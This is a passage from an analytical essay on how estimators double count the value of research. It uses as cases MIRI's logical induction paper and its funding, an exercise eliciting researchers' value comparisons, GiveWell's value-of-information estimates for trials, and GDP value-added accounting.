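Charities that share a donor can compare their records of the same donation, but a concept may help research that starts years later in another organisation, where nobody records how much it helped. The invented agenda's concept was a small example, since 3 of its value of 5 to outsiders came from helping one later agenda. Logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved, is a real one. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies how to make highly capable AI safe, published it in 2016. They and one of their main funders explained in print why they thought it mattered.

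### Probabilities for unproved statements

A person can be unsure how a hidden coin landed, or whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. She has to look at the coin to find out, but she could calculate the digit without observing anything new. Probability theory can represent her doubt about the coin but not about the digit, because it requires that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then every statement logically implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The rule suits only someone who already knows every mathematical truth, a problem that I. J. Good had recognised by 1950.

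Mathematicians often have such doubts, and evidence short of proof changes their minds. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two. They wanted a principled account of such judgements.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each share, equal to the probability it gives the statement, and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one by one, and traders look for prices that don't make sense.

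Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" at 60 cents and "this program outputs 1" at 60 cents. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.20. The program can't output both, so the trader pays out at most $1 and gains at least 20 cents without running the program. If the reasoner repeats the mistake for one program after another, the trader's profits grow without limit.

A shorter paper on the same theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), says that the prices satisfy the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the prices if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. The criterion weakens an older argument for probability theory, which says that a rational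 person's beliefs should never let a bookmaker take money from her for certain. Any bookmaker who knows one more theorem than she does can do that, so the older argument requires her to know every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this requirement by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

### What the paper proves

The main theorem is that, for any process of deduction, some computable set of prices meets the criterion, and the proof constructs one. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades because its strategy treats them as correct. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader has no profitable trades.

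Many other properties follow from the criterion alone. The reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method can predict the digit. It learns that a program can't output both 3 and 4, often long before it could run the program. It keeps its probability for the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 50% on day n" extremely close to 50%, and no efficient method can tell whether that probability is above or below 50%.

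Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a theory of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. The algorithm lacks three: one that is logically incompatible with some of the others, and two that concern efficient use of computing time and the choice of what to think about. Whether it has the other two of the 17 is unclear. Many of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

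### What MIRI and its funder expected of it

Before anyone had solved the problem of logical uncertainty, it was already part of MIRI's plans. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed four topics in the design of reliable AI systems, including reasoning under logical uncertainty. They wrote that a theory of it seemed necessary for two of the other topics, how a system should learn about a world that contains the system itself and how it should judge what would happen if it acted differently. An estimate that listed each topic separately, and valued logical uncertainty partly for its use in the other two, would have counted that part of the value twice before the research began.

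MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, said much of its promise lay in later research. It described a good chance that the theory would open up questions in decision theory and game theory that had long seemed intractable, and expressed cautious optimism about alignment. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a chess player wants by watching her play, and she makes a losing move. The system shouldn't conclude that she wanted to lose, and a formal model of people who haven't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs might help it avoid that mistake.

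The announcement compared logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out exactly. According to MIRI, that theory still led to practical methods that combine many predictors. The Open Philanthropy staff member who led its work on technical AI safety was less hopeful. He had found no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff's theory, had inspired their work.

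In 2017 he estimated that MIRI's research on reasoning and decision-making, once mature, had about a 20% chance of helping significantly in building aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10% chance given the rest of the field. A funder needs the second figure, because the other research will take place anyway.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. It had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's earlier papers (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*), but still found the quality of the research hard to judge. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (Open Philanthropy 2017) then recommended $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The funder's main new reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine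 learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. It remained sceptical overall, but now thought the case much stronger that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also said it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review. In February 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years and described the arguments on both sides as much the same as before (Open Philanthropy 2019).

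In this reasoning, the paper served as evidence about the people who wrote it. Suppose the review raised a funder's estimate of MIRI's chance of a major result from 2% to 5%. Part of the rise might come from the theory, which gave later researchers something to build on. The rest would come from learning that the team could do excellent work, which was already true before the paper appeared. Only the part that comes from the theory counts toward the concept's value. The review was also a reason for the 2017 grant, but the paper doesn't count as a benefit of that grant, because MIRI had published it a year earlier.

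### The research that followed

Within a month of publication, MIRI (2016) listed four follow-up posts on variations of the theory and its mathematical properties, and pointed to discussions on two outside blogs. In one of these, *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the paper "major" and said it addressed a question his readers had raised repeatedly.

The clearest descendants of logical induction come from Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he highlights his essay "Radical Probabilism". He says it could be read as merely explaining the older logical induction result, but he thinks it points to an important change in perspective. He says his research agenda "Learning Normativity" clarifies that change. The same update features infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses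 may all be wrong. It also aims to combine probability with logic, but MIRI doesn't present it as a descendant of logical induction. If the two theories turn out to be substitutes, each adds less when the other exists.

The update also says that research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". This mostly unpublished work sought new foundations for AI that would be easier to align. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wasn't sure whether the theory, its execution or the difficulty of the problem was to blame. An estimator who had valued logical induction partly for its help to that project should reduce that part of their estimate, but the failure doesn't affect the theorem or Demski's work.

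Results that build on logical induction are harder to trace after 2020, because by then MIRI left most of its research unpublished by default, and since 2023 it has put policy and communications ahead of research. The ones MIRI names are all theoretical, so an estimator who credits logical induction with making AI systems safer is still relying on a forecast.

### One gain in two estimates

Because the algorithm is impractical, most of the practical value of logical induction has to come through later work. An estimate of the concept's value will therefore include much of the value of that work, and an estimate of a later project's value will include everything the project achieves, even the part it owes to the concept.

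Suppose the later agenda in the invented example would be worth 60 if it succeeded, and the concept raises its chance of success from 0.10 to 0.15. That increase is worth 0.05 × 60 = 3, and the concept is worth another 2 elsewhere, for a total of 5. The later agenda, valued in full, is worth 0.15 × 60 = 9. The two estimates add up to 14, but before costs a world with both is only 2 + 9 = 11 better than a world with neither, because both estimates include the 3.

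This is harder to notice than double counting a tool within one agenda, where a single estimator has both entries in the same estimate. One person may estimate a concept's value in 2016, and another may estimate a descendant's value in 2020 for a different funder. By then the concept is common knowledge in the field, so the second estimator starts from a chance of 0.15 and has no reason to ask what that chance would have been without a paper published four years earlier.

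The two figures also look like different kinds of thing, because the value that MIRI's announcement placed in new avenues of study was a hope about unspecified work, while an essay published in 2020 is a finished result. Adding the two counts the same gain twice, once as a forecast and again when it arrives. Giving What We Can avoids this by averaging its two ways of valuing pledges. Nobody does the same for concepts, since a forecast like MIRI's doesn't list expected projects that a later estimator could check off.

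### Asking researchers for a number

One way to value a concept is to ask people who know the field. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers in the effective altruism movement to compare 15 works, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each spent an hour or two using an app that showed two works at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app sorted the works as they went, which prevented circular rankings, but the ratios could still be inconsistent with one another.

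Sempere then expressed every value relative to that of one paper, which he set at 1. The paper is about the ways a measure fails once people aim for it. Where several chains of comparisons linked a work to that paper, he took the geometric mean of the values they gave. In his example, three chains that give 60, 20 and 25 produce a value of about 31.

The raters broadly agreed on the order of the works but not on how much their values differed. For one rater, the most valuable work was worth about 130,000 (10<sup>5.1</sup>) times as much as the least valuable, and for another, about four trillion (10<sup>12.6</sup>) times as much. Individual raters also contradicted themselves. One judged a work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These judgments imply that the first was 400 times as valuable as the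 fourth, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. In another case, two ways of comparing the same pair of works gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

Sempere had hoped to turn the combined ratings into a unit of research value that could guide funding. After seeing the results, he wanted to improve the method first. The sample was small, with six people who spent an hour or two each, and he thought they would have been more consistent with more time.

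It's unclear from the exercise whether a rater's figure for an early work includes the value of later work that built on it. Sempere describes the ratings as relative counterfactual values, but some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. He says that if he repeated the exercise, he would make everyone use the same measure, whether counterfactual, Shapley or total value. The choice matters a great deal for Shannon's paper. Its total value might include much of modern communications, while its counterfactual value is only what the world gained by getting the theory sooner than it otherwise would have. One rater, Linch Zhang, commented that he had little intuition for such effects, such as what difference it makes if one model of information theory appears before another.

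Another rater, Gavin Leech, explained how he could rate *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of AI, eleven orders of magnitude above a stub wiki article. He estimated that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, a subject over 1,000 times as important and 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplying by readers probably counts some of the book's descendants, because some readers go on to write works of their own.

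If some raters include descendants and others don't, the founding works will be much further from the rest in some lists than in others. This may explain part of the gap between 5.1 and 12.6 orders of magnitude, though the data aren't enough to distinguish it from real disagreement. A single rater may also be inconsistent about this, leaving a descendant out of the founding work's value when he compares the two directly but including it when he compares the founding work with something unrelated.

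Statistical methods can reduce the noise. One reader suggested placing all the works on a single logarithmic scale that fits the stated ratios as closely as possible, and Jonas Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022) examines how to estimate values from such data. But a better fit doesn't show what the raters meant. Their meaning matters more if each rater's values are converted into shares of the total, as Sempere planned to do in his next version. Suppose a rater gives a founding work 100, including 40 for a later work that depended on it, and gives the later work 40 as well. The values add up to 140, so the founding work's share appears to be 71%. But the two works are worth 100 together, so if the later work keeps its 40, the founding work's share is 60%.

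### Crediting the rise or subtracting the concept

An estimator can avoid the overlap by crediting the concept only with the increase it causes in later work's chances of success. The later agenda is then counted at the value it would have had without the concept, 0.10 × 60 = 6. Alternatively, the estimator can credit the concept with more of the later work's value and count only the remainder for the later work. A rater who credits the concept with everything that followed from it might value it at 11, the 2 from elsewhere plus the later agenda's whole 9. The later agenda then adds 0 to the total.

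| Treatment | Concept | Later agenda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad figure, later agenda in full | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Rise only, later agenda in full | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Rise only, later agenda without the concept | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Broad figure, later agenda net of it | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Crediting the rise is better for a funder deciding whether to pay for the concept, because it measures the difference the payment makes. GiveWell calculates an increment of this kind for research that may change later grants. The drawback is that the estimator must guess the chance of success without the concept. Subtraction is more useful when someone gives a single figure for a past work, as Sempere's raters did, but only if they say which later works the figure includes. A future exercise could ask raters for that list.

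The two treatments give the same entries when the later work would have been impossible without the concept, because the rise in the chance of success is then the whole chance. Soares and Fallenstein came close to saying this about logical uncertainty, but they thought some theory of it was necessary, not logical induction in particular. Andrew Critch, who helped write *Logical Induction*, said in seminar slides on the paper (2016) that he had not expected a solution of this kind for at least a decade. If he was right, the theory's credit is the value of having it perhaps ten years early. If another group was close to a similar theory, the credit is much smaller.

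The later agenda can be worth funding even if its line in the table is zero. Once the concept exists, it will continue to exist whether or not the agenda is funded, so a funder should compare the agenda's cost with the full 9. At a cost of 8 the agenda is worth funding, even though both consistent rows of the table show less than 8. Those rows are for adding up a portfolio or a history, where the concept has its own line.

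A concept can also lead to work that leads to further work, as "Radical Probabilism" led to "Learning Normativity". Suppose that success in the later agenda would raise a third project's chance of success by 0.2, and that the third project would be worth 100. That help is worth 20, which the later agenda's value of 60 should already include. The concept's value of 3 then includes 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the third project, and adding that 1 separately would count it twice.

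## GiveWell's estimates for research grants

GiveWell funds research on global health and poverty. It has much better data for estimating what that research adds to later decisions than anyone has for a concept like logical induction. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) reports 18 grants in 2025, totaling about $39 million, made specifically to improve later funding decisions.

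GiveWell judges research grants partly by their value of information, the expected gain from making better decisions with the information than without it. As Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) explain in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*, money spent on a trial can't pay for existing programmes, but the result may let GiveWell spend much larger sums more effectively later.

### Crediting only the difference

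GiveWell rates programmes against cash transfers to very poor households. A programme rated 10 does ten times as much good per dollar as the cash. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown works through a trial that costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of raising GiveWell's rating of a programme to 11. If it does, GiveWell would move $10 million a year to that programme for ten years, from uses rated 10.

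Yearly value of the trial = chance of a change of mind × money moved × (new rating − rating of the alternative) × value of a dollar of cash transfers

GiveWell counts value in units, where one unit is the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for a year. One dollar of cash transfers produces 0.003355 units. If GiveWell changes its mind, the gain is $10 million × (11 − 10) × 0.003355, or about 34,000 units a year. Multiplying by 30% gives about 10,000 units a year. Over ten years, with later years discounted, the trial is worth about 82,000 units. Cash transfers of $2 million would produce about 6,700 units, so the trial's rating is 12.

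Crediting the trial with the full 11 would give a rating of 134. The table shows why that is wrong. Its figures are in millions of dollars' worth of cash transfers and cover ten years of the $10 million, discounted at 4%, which reproduces Brown's total.

| What GiveWell does | Value of the $10 million a year |
|---|---|
| Funds no trial | 811 |
| Funds the trial and keeps its view | 811 |
| Funds the trial and changes its mind | 892 |
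| Funds the trial, average over both results | 835 |

The trial adds 835 − 811 = 24. An estimator using the full rating would credit it with 0.3 × 892 = 268, but 243 of that would have existed anyway, because the money was already doing good elsewhere.

Even the 24 can be counted twice. When GiveWell later estimates the value of its grants to the programme, it will use the rating of 11, which already includes the improvement, much as the value of a later research agenda includes the help it got from an earlier concept. Someone adding up the whole decade should therefore count either 835 for the grants and nothing for the trial, or 811 for the grants and 24 for the trial.

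The $2 million for the trial could also be spent on programmes. At a rating of 10, it would produce 20, so the trial comes out ahead by only about 4. If the chance of a change of mind were below about 25%, GiveWell would do better to fund the programmes.

Brown calls the $100 million that a trial could influence the "size of the prize", but that money is a cost rather than the trial's benefit. GiveWell spent $4 million on a trial of New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian families small sums when they vaccinate their children. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times as large as GiveWell had expected, and more than $100 million in further grants followed. The trial's benefit is the extra good that the money did at New Incentives compared with wherever GiveWell would otherwise have sent it.

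Trials with disappointing results can be just as valuable. GiveWell put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for work in the hungry months. The programme had no effect on migration in 2017 and raised it by 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22–40 points in earlier trials. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year. Other funders paid for part of this trial, so crediting the whole benefit to GiveWell's $250,000 would overstate the return, as the charities in Savoie's example did.

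GiveWell gives a trial no credit if it leaves GiveWell's spending unchanged. In its estimate for a $10 million trial of water chlorination, GiveWell expected to spend $46 million a year on chlorination without the trial. It gave a 70% chance that the result would change nothing, and entered zero for that case. The trial's value comes from a 15% chance of moving $14 million a year away from chlorination and a 15% chance of moving $39 million a year towards it, which together give the trial a rating of 12. Both chances are guesses, and doubling them would double the rating.

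### A trial that also delivers a programme

Some trials help people directly while they produce information. A trial of free eyeglasses could do both, and GiveWell has published its spreadsheet for such a trial. The spreadsheet has separate lines for information value and direct benefits. GiveWell adds the two, divides by the cost of the grant and adjusts the result.

Nobody knows how good GiveWell's other options will be when the trial ends, so the estimate uses three possible ratings for them, weighted by probability.

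| | Alternative rated 8 | Alternative rated 10 | Alternative rated 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Chance of moving money towards glasses | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Money moved towards glasses, $ million a year | 8.6 | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| Chance of moving money away from glasses | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Money moved away from glasses, $ million a year | 34 | 24 | 17 |
| Information value, units | 177,593 | 186,473 | 170,489 |

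GiveWell assumes in every case the trial would move the money to something exactly one point better, so the increment is again 1. The weighted average is about 180,000 units. Dividing this by the $3.8 million grant gives a rating of 14.

GiveWell counts no direct benefits for this grant because another funder, the Livelihood Impact Fund, paid $1 million for the glasses. GiveWell rates the glasses themselves at 13. If GiveWell had paid for them too, the direct benefits would be $1 million × 13 × 0.00335, or about 44,000 units. The total would be 223,000 units for $4.8 million, which is still a rating of about 14. Adding the two ratings instead of the two values would wrongly give 27, because each rating measures value relative to a different cost.

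GiveWell then subtracts 20% for the risk that the trial gives a misleading result and 10% for the chance that someone else would have funded it within a few years. It adds 20% for the trial's influence on other funders and researchers. The final rating is 13.

The information line seems to contain the opposite of double counting, because it discounts the same benefit twice. In the middle column, GiveWell estimates a 30% chance that it would not fund glasses without a trial. It uses this 30% to reduce both the money that a good result would move, from $34.4 million a year to $10.3 million, and the chance of moving that money, from 67% to 20%. Either reduction would be right alone. GiveWell treats the 70% chance that it would fund glasses anyway in the same way when it estimates the value of a bad result. Applying each percentage once would double the information value in all three columns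 and bring the rating before adjustments to 28. GiveWell may have wanted to be cautious, but it already makes a separate deduction for errors.

GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative* describes a trial with direct benefits. In 2023 GiveWell gave the non-profit $6.6 million to distribute zinc and oral rehydration solution, a cheap treatment for dehydration from diarrhoea, to households with young children in Bauchi, Nigeria. About $4.1 million paid for the distribution and $2.4 million for measuring its effect. Some areas received the supplies later than others so that researchers could compare them. GiveWell expected the distribution to prevent about 2,000 deaths and rated it at 17, excluding the cost of the evaluation. It rated the whole grant, including the value of what it would learn, at 24.

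GiveWell's outline of the calculation includes the distribution in the 24, so adding these figures to get 41 would count the distribution twice. A reader could easily do this, particularly because GiveWell in one place describes the 24 as the value of the information alone. The distribution is worth as much as $71 million in cash transfers (17 × $4.15 million) and the whole grant as much as $158 million (24 × $6.59 million), which leaves about $87 million for the information. Without the value of the information, the grant's rating would be about 10.7, barely above GiveWell's threshold of 10.

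In 2024 GiveWell added $1.2 million for researchers to collect data for a full year after the distribution, and lowered the grant's rating from 24 to 20. The higher cost accounts for the whole fall, since the rating multiplied by the grant's size in millions of dollars (20 × 7.77 = 155) is about the same as before. GiveWell gave good reasons for wanting the extra data, such as learning how quickly families use up their supplies, but the new rating seems to include no benefit from the data. By that rating, the enlarged grant was still worthwhile on average, but whether the extension was worth $1.2 million depends on what it added.

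By March 2026 the distributors had reached about 80% of households with young children, and use of the solution had risen. GiveWell is considering whether to fund the programme on a larger scale. If it does, the trial should get credit only for the difference between this programme and the alternative, and only for money that GiveWell would not have given anyway. Before the trial, GiveWell estimated that if the alternative had a rating of 10, there was about a one in three chance that it would fund the programme without a trial.

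The value of information is easier to separate from the value of treatment when each is funded by its own grant. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* gives the example of MiracleFeet, a charity that treats children born with clubfoot. GiveWell funded the treatment with one grant and intensive monitoring with another, so the value of the information counts only toward the monitoring grant.

### The same lives each year

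GiveWell has also asked whether it counts the same lives more than once in its main estimates. Three of the programmes it recommends, which provide insecticide-treated nets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A, reach the same children repeatedly until they are five. GiveWell estimates the benefit of one round at a time and assumes that each round saves different children. If medicine saves a weak child from dying of malaria at one and again at two, GiveWell counts two lives saved.

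GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) tests how much this matters, using a million children who receive malaria medicine for five years.

| Assumption | Lives saved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Different children each year (GiveWell's model) | 12,500 | |
| Same children each year, constant risk | 2,500 | −80% |
| Same children each year, risk highest in infancy | 5,654 | −55% |
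| 20% overlap between years, risk highest in infancy | 11,131 | −11% |
| 40% overlap between years, risk highest in infancy | 9,761 | −22% |

GiveWell's best guess is that the overlap is 20%, so it thinks it overstates the lives saved by about a tenth. Most malaria deaths come in the first two years of life, which leaves fewer lives to count again later. The places where malaria is worst and the children in most danger also change from year to year.

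The 20% is rough, because nobody can identify the children whom the medicine saved. GiveWell instead used data on children who had left hospital after severe illness. In one Kenyan study, 9.3% of young children treated for severe anaemia died within a year, about 27 times the rate GiveWell assumes for all children under five. GiveWell therefore assumed that a child saved one year is 40 times as likely as others to die the next, which gives an overlap of 20%. It also assumed that the extra risk lasts only a year, which probably makes the overlap too small. Keeping the overlap at 20% in later years probably makes it too large, and GiveWell assumes that these errors cancel.

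Trials that stopped preventive treatment early help test whether the medicine only postponed deaths. If it did, more children should have died after treatment stopped, but most of the trials found no such rise. GiveWell gives this evidence little weight because many of the trials were too small to detect a rise.

A correction of 11% can matter in Brown's example because the whole value of the trial comes from the difference between 11 and 10. If the rating of 11 overstated the lives saved by this much and the rating of 10 did not, the programme's true rating would be 9.8 and moving money to it would do harm. If both ratings were too high by the same proportion, the order would stay the same and the trial would lose only 11% of its value.

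The error arises from splitting one five-year programme into yearly estimates and adding them up. Estimating the five years together avoids it and applies the same test as EPA's adding-up condition for regulations. A related unanswered question in GiveWell's *Research Strategy* is how to model nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and rehydration solution when children in one area receive them all. Separate estimates would count some prevented deaths twice, because either nets or medicine alone would have saved some of the same children, just as either an audit or better prediction could prevent the same disaster.

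### What an alignment funder can use

An alignment funder can value the information from a research project by how much it improves later decisions. If it changes no decision, it has no value as information. A failed project can therefore have value beyond any tools it produces. In the eyeglasses estimate, 70% of the value comes from learning that the programme is worse than GiveWell thought. The value of Google DeepMind's negative result on sparse autoencoders is what the researchers achieved with the time it freed, minus what they would have achieved by continuing.

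Nobody has measured either amount, which makes the method hard to transfer. Suppose the invented agenda's funder plans to spend 10 on a second agenda of the same kind. If the first one fails, the second would be worth only 12, and the funder would switch to another project worth 15. Learning that the first agenda failed is then worth 3, which adds 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 to that agenda's benefit of 34.25. But if the funder knows only that the other project is worth between 10 and 20, the addition could be from 0 to 7.6.

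Small errors in the alternative's rating matter because the increment is the difference between two similar numbers. In Brown's example, raising the alternative's rating from 10 to 10.5 would cut the trial's rating from 12 to 6. GiveWell can limit such errors because it has years of evidence on programmes that compete for the same money, but its ratings still depend on judgement. After a survey of the people its programmes serve, GiveWell raised the value it assigns to preventing a young child's death from 47 units in 2019 to 100 in 2020.

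Coefficient Giving also has a numerical threshold for grants, and converts indirect effects such as faster scientific progress into gains in health or income to compare them. For alignment research, a funder would have to estimate how much a result lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A funder without a common threshold can still identify the project that would otherwise get the money and have the same person estimate the value of both projects. An error that inflates both estimates by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, although it inflates the difference between them.

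GiveWell also controls most of the money in its calculation, so a 20% addition for influence on others is plausible. In alignment, much of the benefit comes when AI companies and other researchers change their plans, so influence on others could be the largest part of the estimate. Those companies and researchers may claim credit for the same improvement, as the fundraising charities did with their shared donors.

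Grant summaries can also list the same benefit twice under different names, as Nanda's list of arguments for interpretability does. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly*, on a 2025 grant to test new versions of a cash-transfer programme, lists both "learning value" and "optionality" among the reasons for the grant. Learning which versions work gives GiveWell the option to expand them, so the two reasons largely overlap. The summary gives a figure only for the option, 12 times the cash benchmark, so the estimate doesn't count the benefit twice.

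## How the accounting rules compare

In all six cases, a gain depends on at least two contributors, and an estimator who values each contributor separately can count the whole gain each time. For each case, the table lists the gain, a rule that prevents double counting, and the problem that remains even with the rule.

| Case | Gain an estimator could count twice | Rule that prevents it | Remaining weakness |
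|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The tool's help towards understanding a whole model | Remove the tool and recalculate every line | For uses such as monitoring training, nobody has published a comparison with the next best method |
| Large Hadron Collider | The help that software gives physicists, and the work scientists put into papers | Count only outside users, value discoveries at zero and cancel papers against pay | The estimate omits the main goal, and some of its other lines may overlap |
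| AI safety fellowships | Research by people whom a fellowship trained and an agenda employed | Give each person one line and subtract all the training costs | There is little evidence on what the same people would have done without the training |
| Fundraising charities | Donations that needed several organisations | Value the organisations jointly, then divide the credit | The shares depend on who counts as a contributor |
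| Logical induction | A concept's help to later research | Credit the concept with the rise in later projects' chances, and value those projects without it | Someone has to guess the chances without the concept |
| GiveWell's research grants | The improvement in later grants that a trial makes possible | Credit the trial only with the difference from the alternative, and leave that difference out of the later grants | A small error in the alternative's rating changes the result a great deal |

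The cases differ in how easily someone can check one entry against the other. The Milan team that valued the collider had every line in one estimate, so it could adjust one line after looking at another. The charities had separate reports but could compare donors. For logical induction, no record connects the two entries.

The cases also differ in what an estimator can measure. The Milan team had salaries and software prices, the charities could trace dollars, and GiveWell had a common unit for everything it funds. The three AI safety cases have no comparable measure, so an estimator usually has to guess the size of any overlap they want to remove.

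### Three rules for one agenda

Most of the rules in the table are versions of three general ones. An estimator can count only final outcomes, count what each component adds to the others, or set the total first and then divide it. The invented agenda is worth 34.25 under all three.

Counting final outcomes by branch gives the original 20 for success and 14.25 for failure, with no separate line for the tool's help to the agenda's own staff. The method needs few entries, but it can mislead a funder considering cutting one component. The tool appears only as the 3.80 that outsiders gain in the failure branch. If the tool cost 5, a funder who looked only at that entry would cancel it, although the agenda would lose much more than 5 without it.

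Value added measures that loss. Without the tool, the chance of success is 0.03 and the remaining byproducts are worth 11, so the project is worth 0.03 × 400 + 0.97 × 11 = 22.67. The tool adds the other 11.58. The removal test for interpretability tools gave 22.55 and 11.70 because it assumed that outsiders would be worse off without the tool even if the agenda succeeded. Here, success gives them something just as good, which moves 0.12 from the tool to the rest of the project and leaves the total unchanged.

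The order in which the tool and the agenda are counted matters more. If someone had built the tool without the agenda, it would be worth 4 to outsiders, and the agenda would then add 30.25. The total is 34.25 in either order, but the tool adds 11.58 if it comes after the agenda and 4 if it comes before. Anyone who quotes a figure for value added should also state what was already in place.

Under the third rule, the estimator calculates the total of 34.25 by branch and then divides it. A split in proportion to the two budgets gives the agenda 28.54 and the fellowship 5.71. If the funder wants to credit the tool instead, its Shapley value is (11.58 + 4) / 2 = 7.79, which leaves 26.46 for the rest of the project. As with the fundraising charities, these shares can't inflate the total, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if the funder withdrew one component.

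| Rule | Entries | Total | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes by branch | 20 for success, 14.25 for failure | 34.25 | Whether to fund the whole project |
| Value added, tool last | 22.67 without the tool, 11.58 for the tool | 34.25 | Whether to pay for the tool when the rest will go ahead |
| Joint total, then shares | 26.46 for the rest, 7.79 for the tool | 34.25 | How to report credit afterwards |

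The excess appears when an estimator mixes entries from two rules. Suppose she counts success, people and the concept by branch, at 20, 5.70 and 4.75, but enters the tool at its value added of 11.58. The total is 42.03, which is 7.78 too high, because the 20 for success already includes the tool's help.

In the opposite mixture, she values success, people and the concept as they would be without the tool, at 22.67, and adds only the tool's value to outsiders, 3.80. The total, 26.47, is 7.78 too low because it leaves out the tool's help to the staff.

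The careless total of 52 mixes the rules more extensively. It uses the branch rule for success and value added for the tool and the people. Most of these entries are defensible on their own, so reading the list one line at a time doesn't reveal the error.

### Value added in national accounts

National statisticians face the same problem when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what a country produces in a year. Much of what firms sell goes into other firms' products, so adding up all sales would count some output twice. Macmillan's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a section of an economics textbook, describes an economy with three producers.

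| Producer | Sales, $ | Inputs bought, $ | Value added, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | 4,200 | 0 | 4,200 |
| Steel | 9,000 | 4,200 | 4,800 |
| Cars | 21,500 | 9,000 | 12,500 |
| Total | 34,700 | 13,200 | 21,500 |

Only the cars reach a final buyer, so GDP is $21,500. Adding up all the sales gives $34,700, which counts the ore three times and the steelmaker's contribution twice.

The United Nations' *Introduction* to a draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for statistics such as GDP, describes GDP as the sum of all domestic producers' value added. Statisticians can also derive it from spending on final products or from the incomes that production generates. These three methods resemble the three rules for the agenda. Spending on final products corresponds to final outcomes, and the income method divides the total among the people who produced it.

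Use of the agenda's tool by its own staff is intermediate, like carmakers' use of steel, while use by outsiders is final, like households' use of steel. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, makes the same distinction. Under the standard in its *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2011), an estimate of GDP is accurate when it includes all production for final use and none for intermediate use.

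The same gain may appear in two places, as with the agenda's and the fellowship's reports, as long as nobody adds the two figures together. National accountants record most transactions twice, once for each party, without inflating GDP, because they know which entries belong in the sum.

The comparison is weaker on prices. A steelmaker charges for its steel, but nobody sells the tool to the agenda's staff. When a firm writes software for its own use, the Bureau of Economic Analysis values it at the price of similar software or at what it cost to produce. Neither figure would help much in valuing the tool, which might cost 1 to write and still raise the value of the success line by 8. The estimator has to judge how much the tool changes the chance of success.

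Things that last for years are harder to handle. GDP includes a new machine as investment in the year a firm buys it, and in later years it includes the goods the machine helps to make, so part of the machine's value counts twice over its life. Statisticians can correct this by subtracting depreciation, the value the machine loses each year. The United Nations' *Production account*, another chapter of the standard, says that value added should exclude depreciation, but it allows the gross figure because depreciation is difficult to measure and people have long used gross figures. In 2011 the Bureau of Economic Analysis planned to treat research spending as investment too, starting in 2013.

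A concept such as logical induction also helps produce results years later. It doesn't wear out, but the forecast of its future usefulness shrinks as later projects turn it into results. Adding the original forecast to the full value of those results gives a gross figure. In the invented example, valuing the later agenda at 6 instead of 9 has the same effect as subtracting depreciation.

### Byproducts in cost accounting

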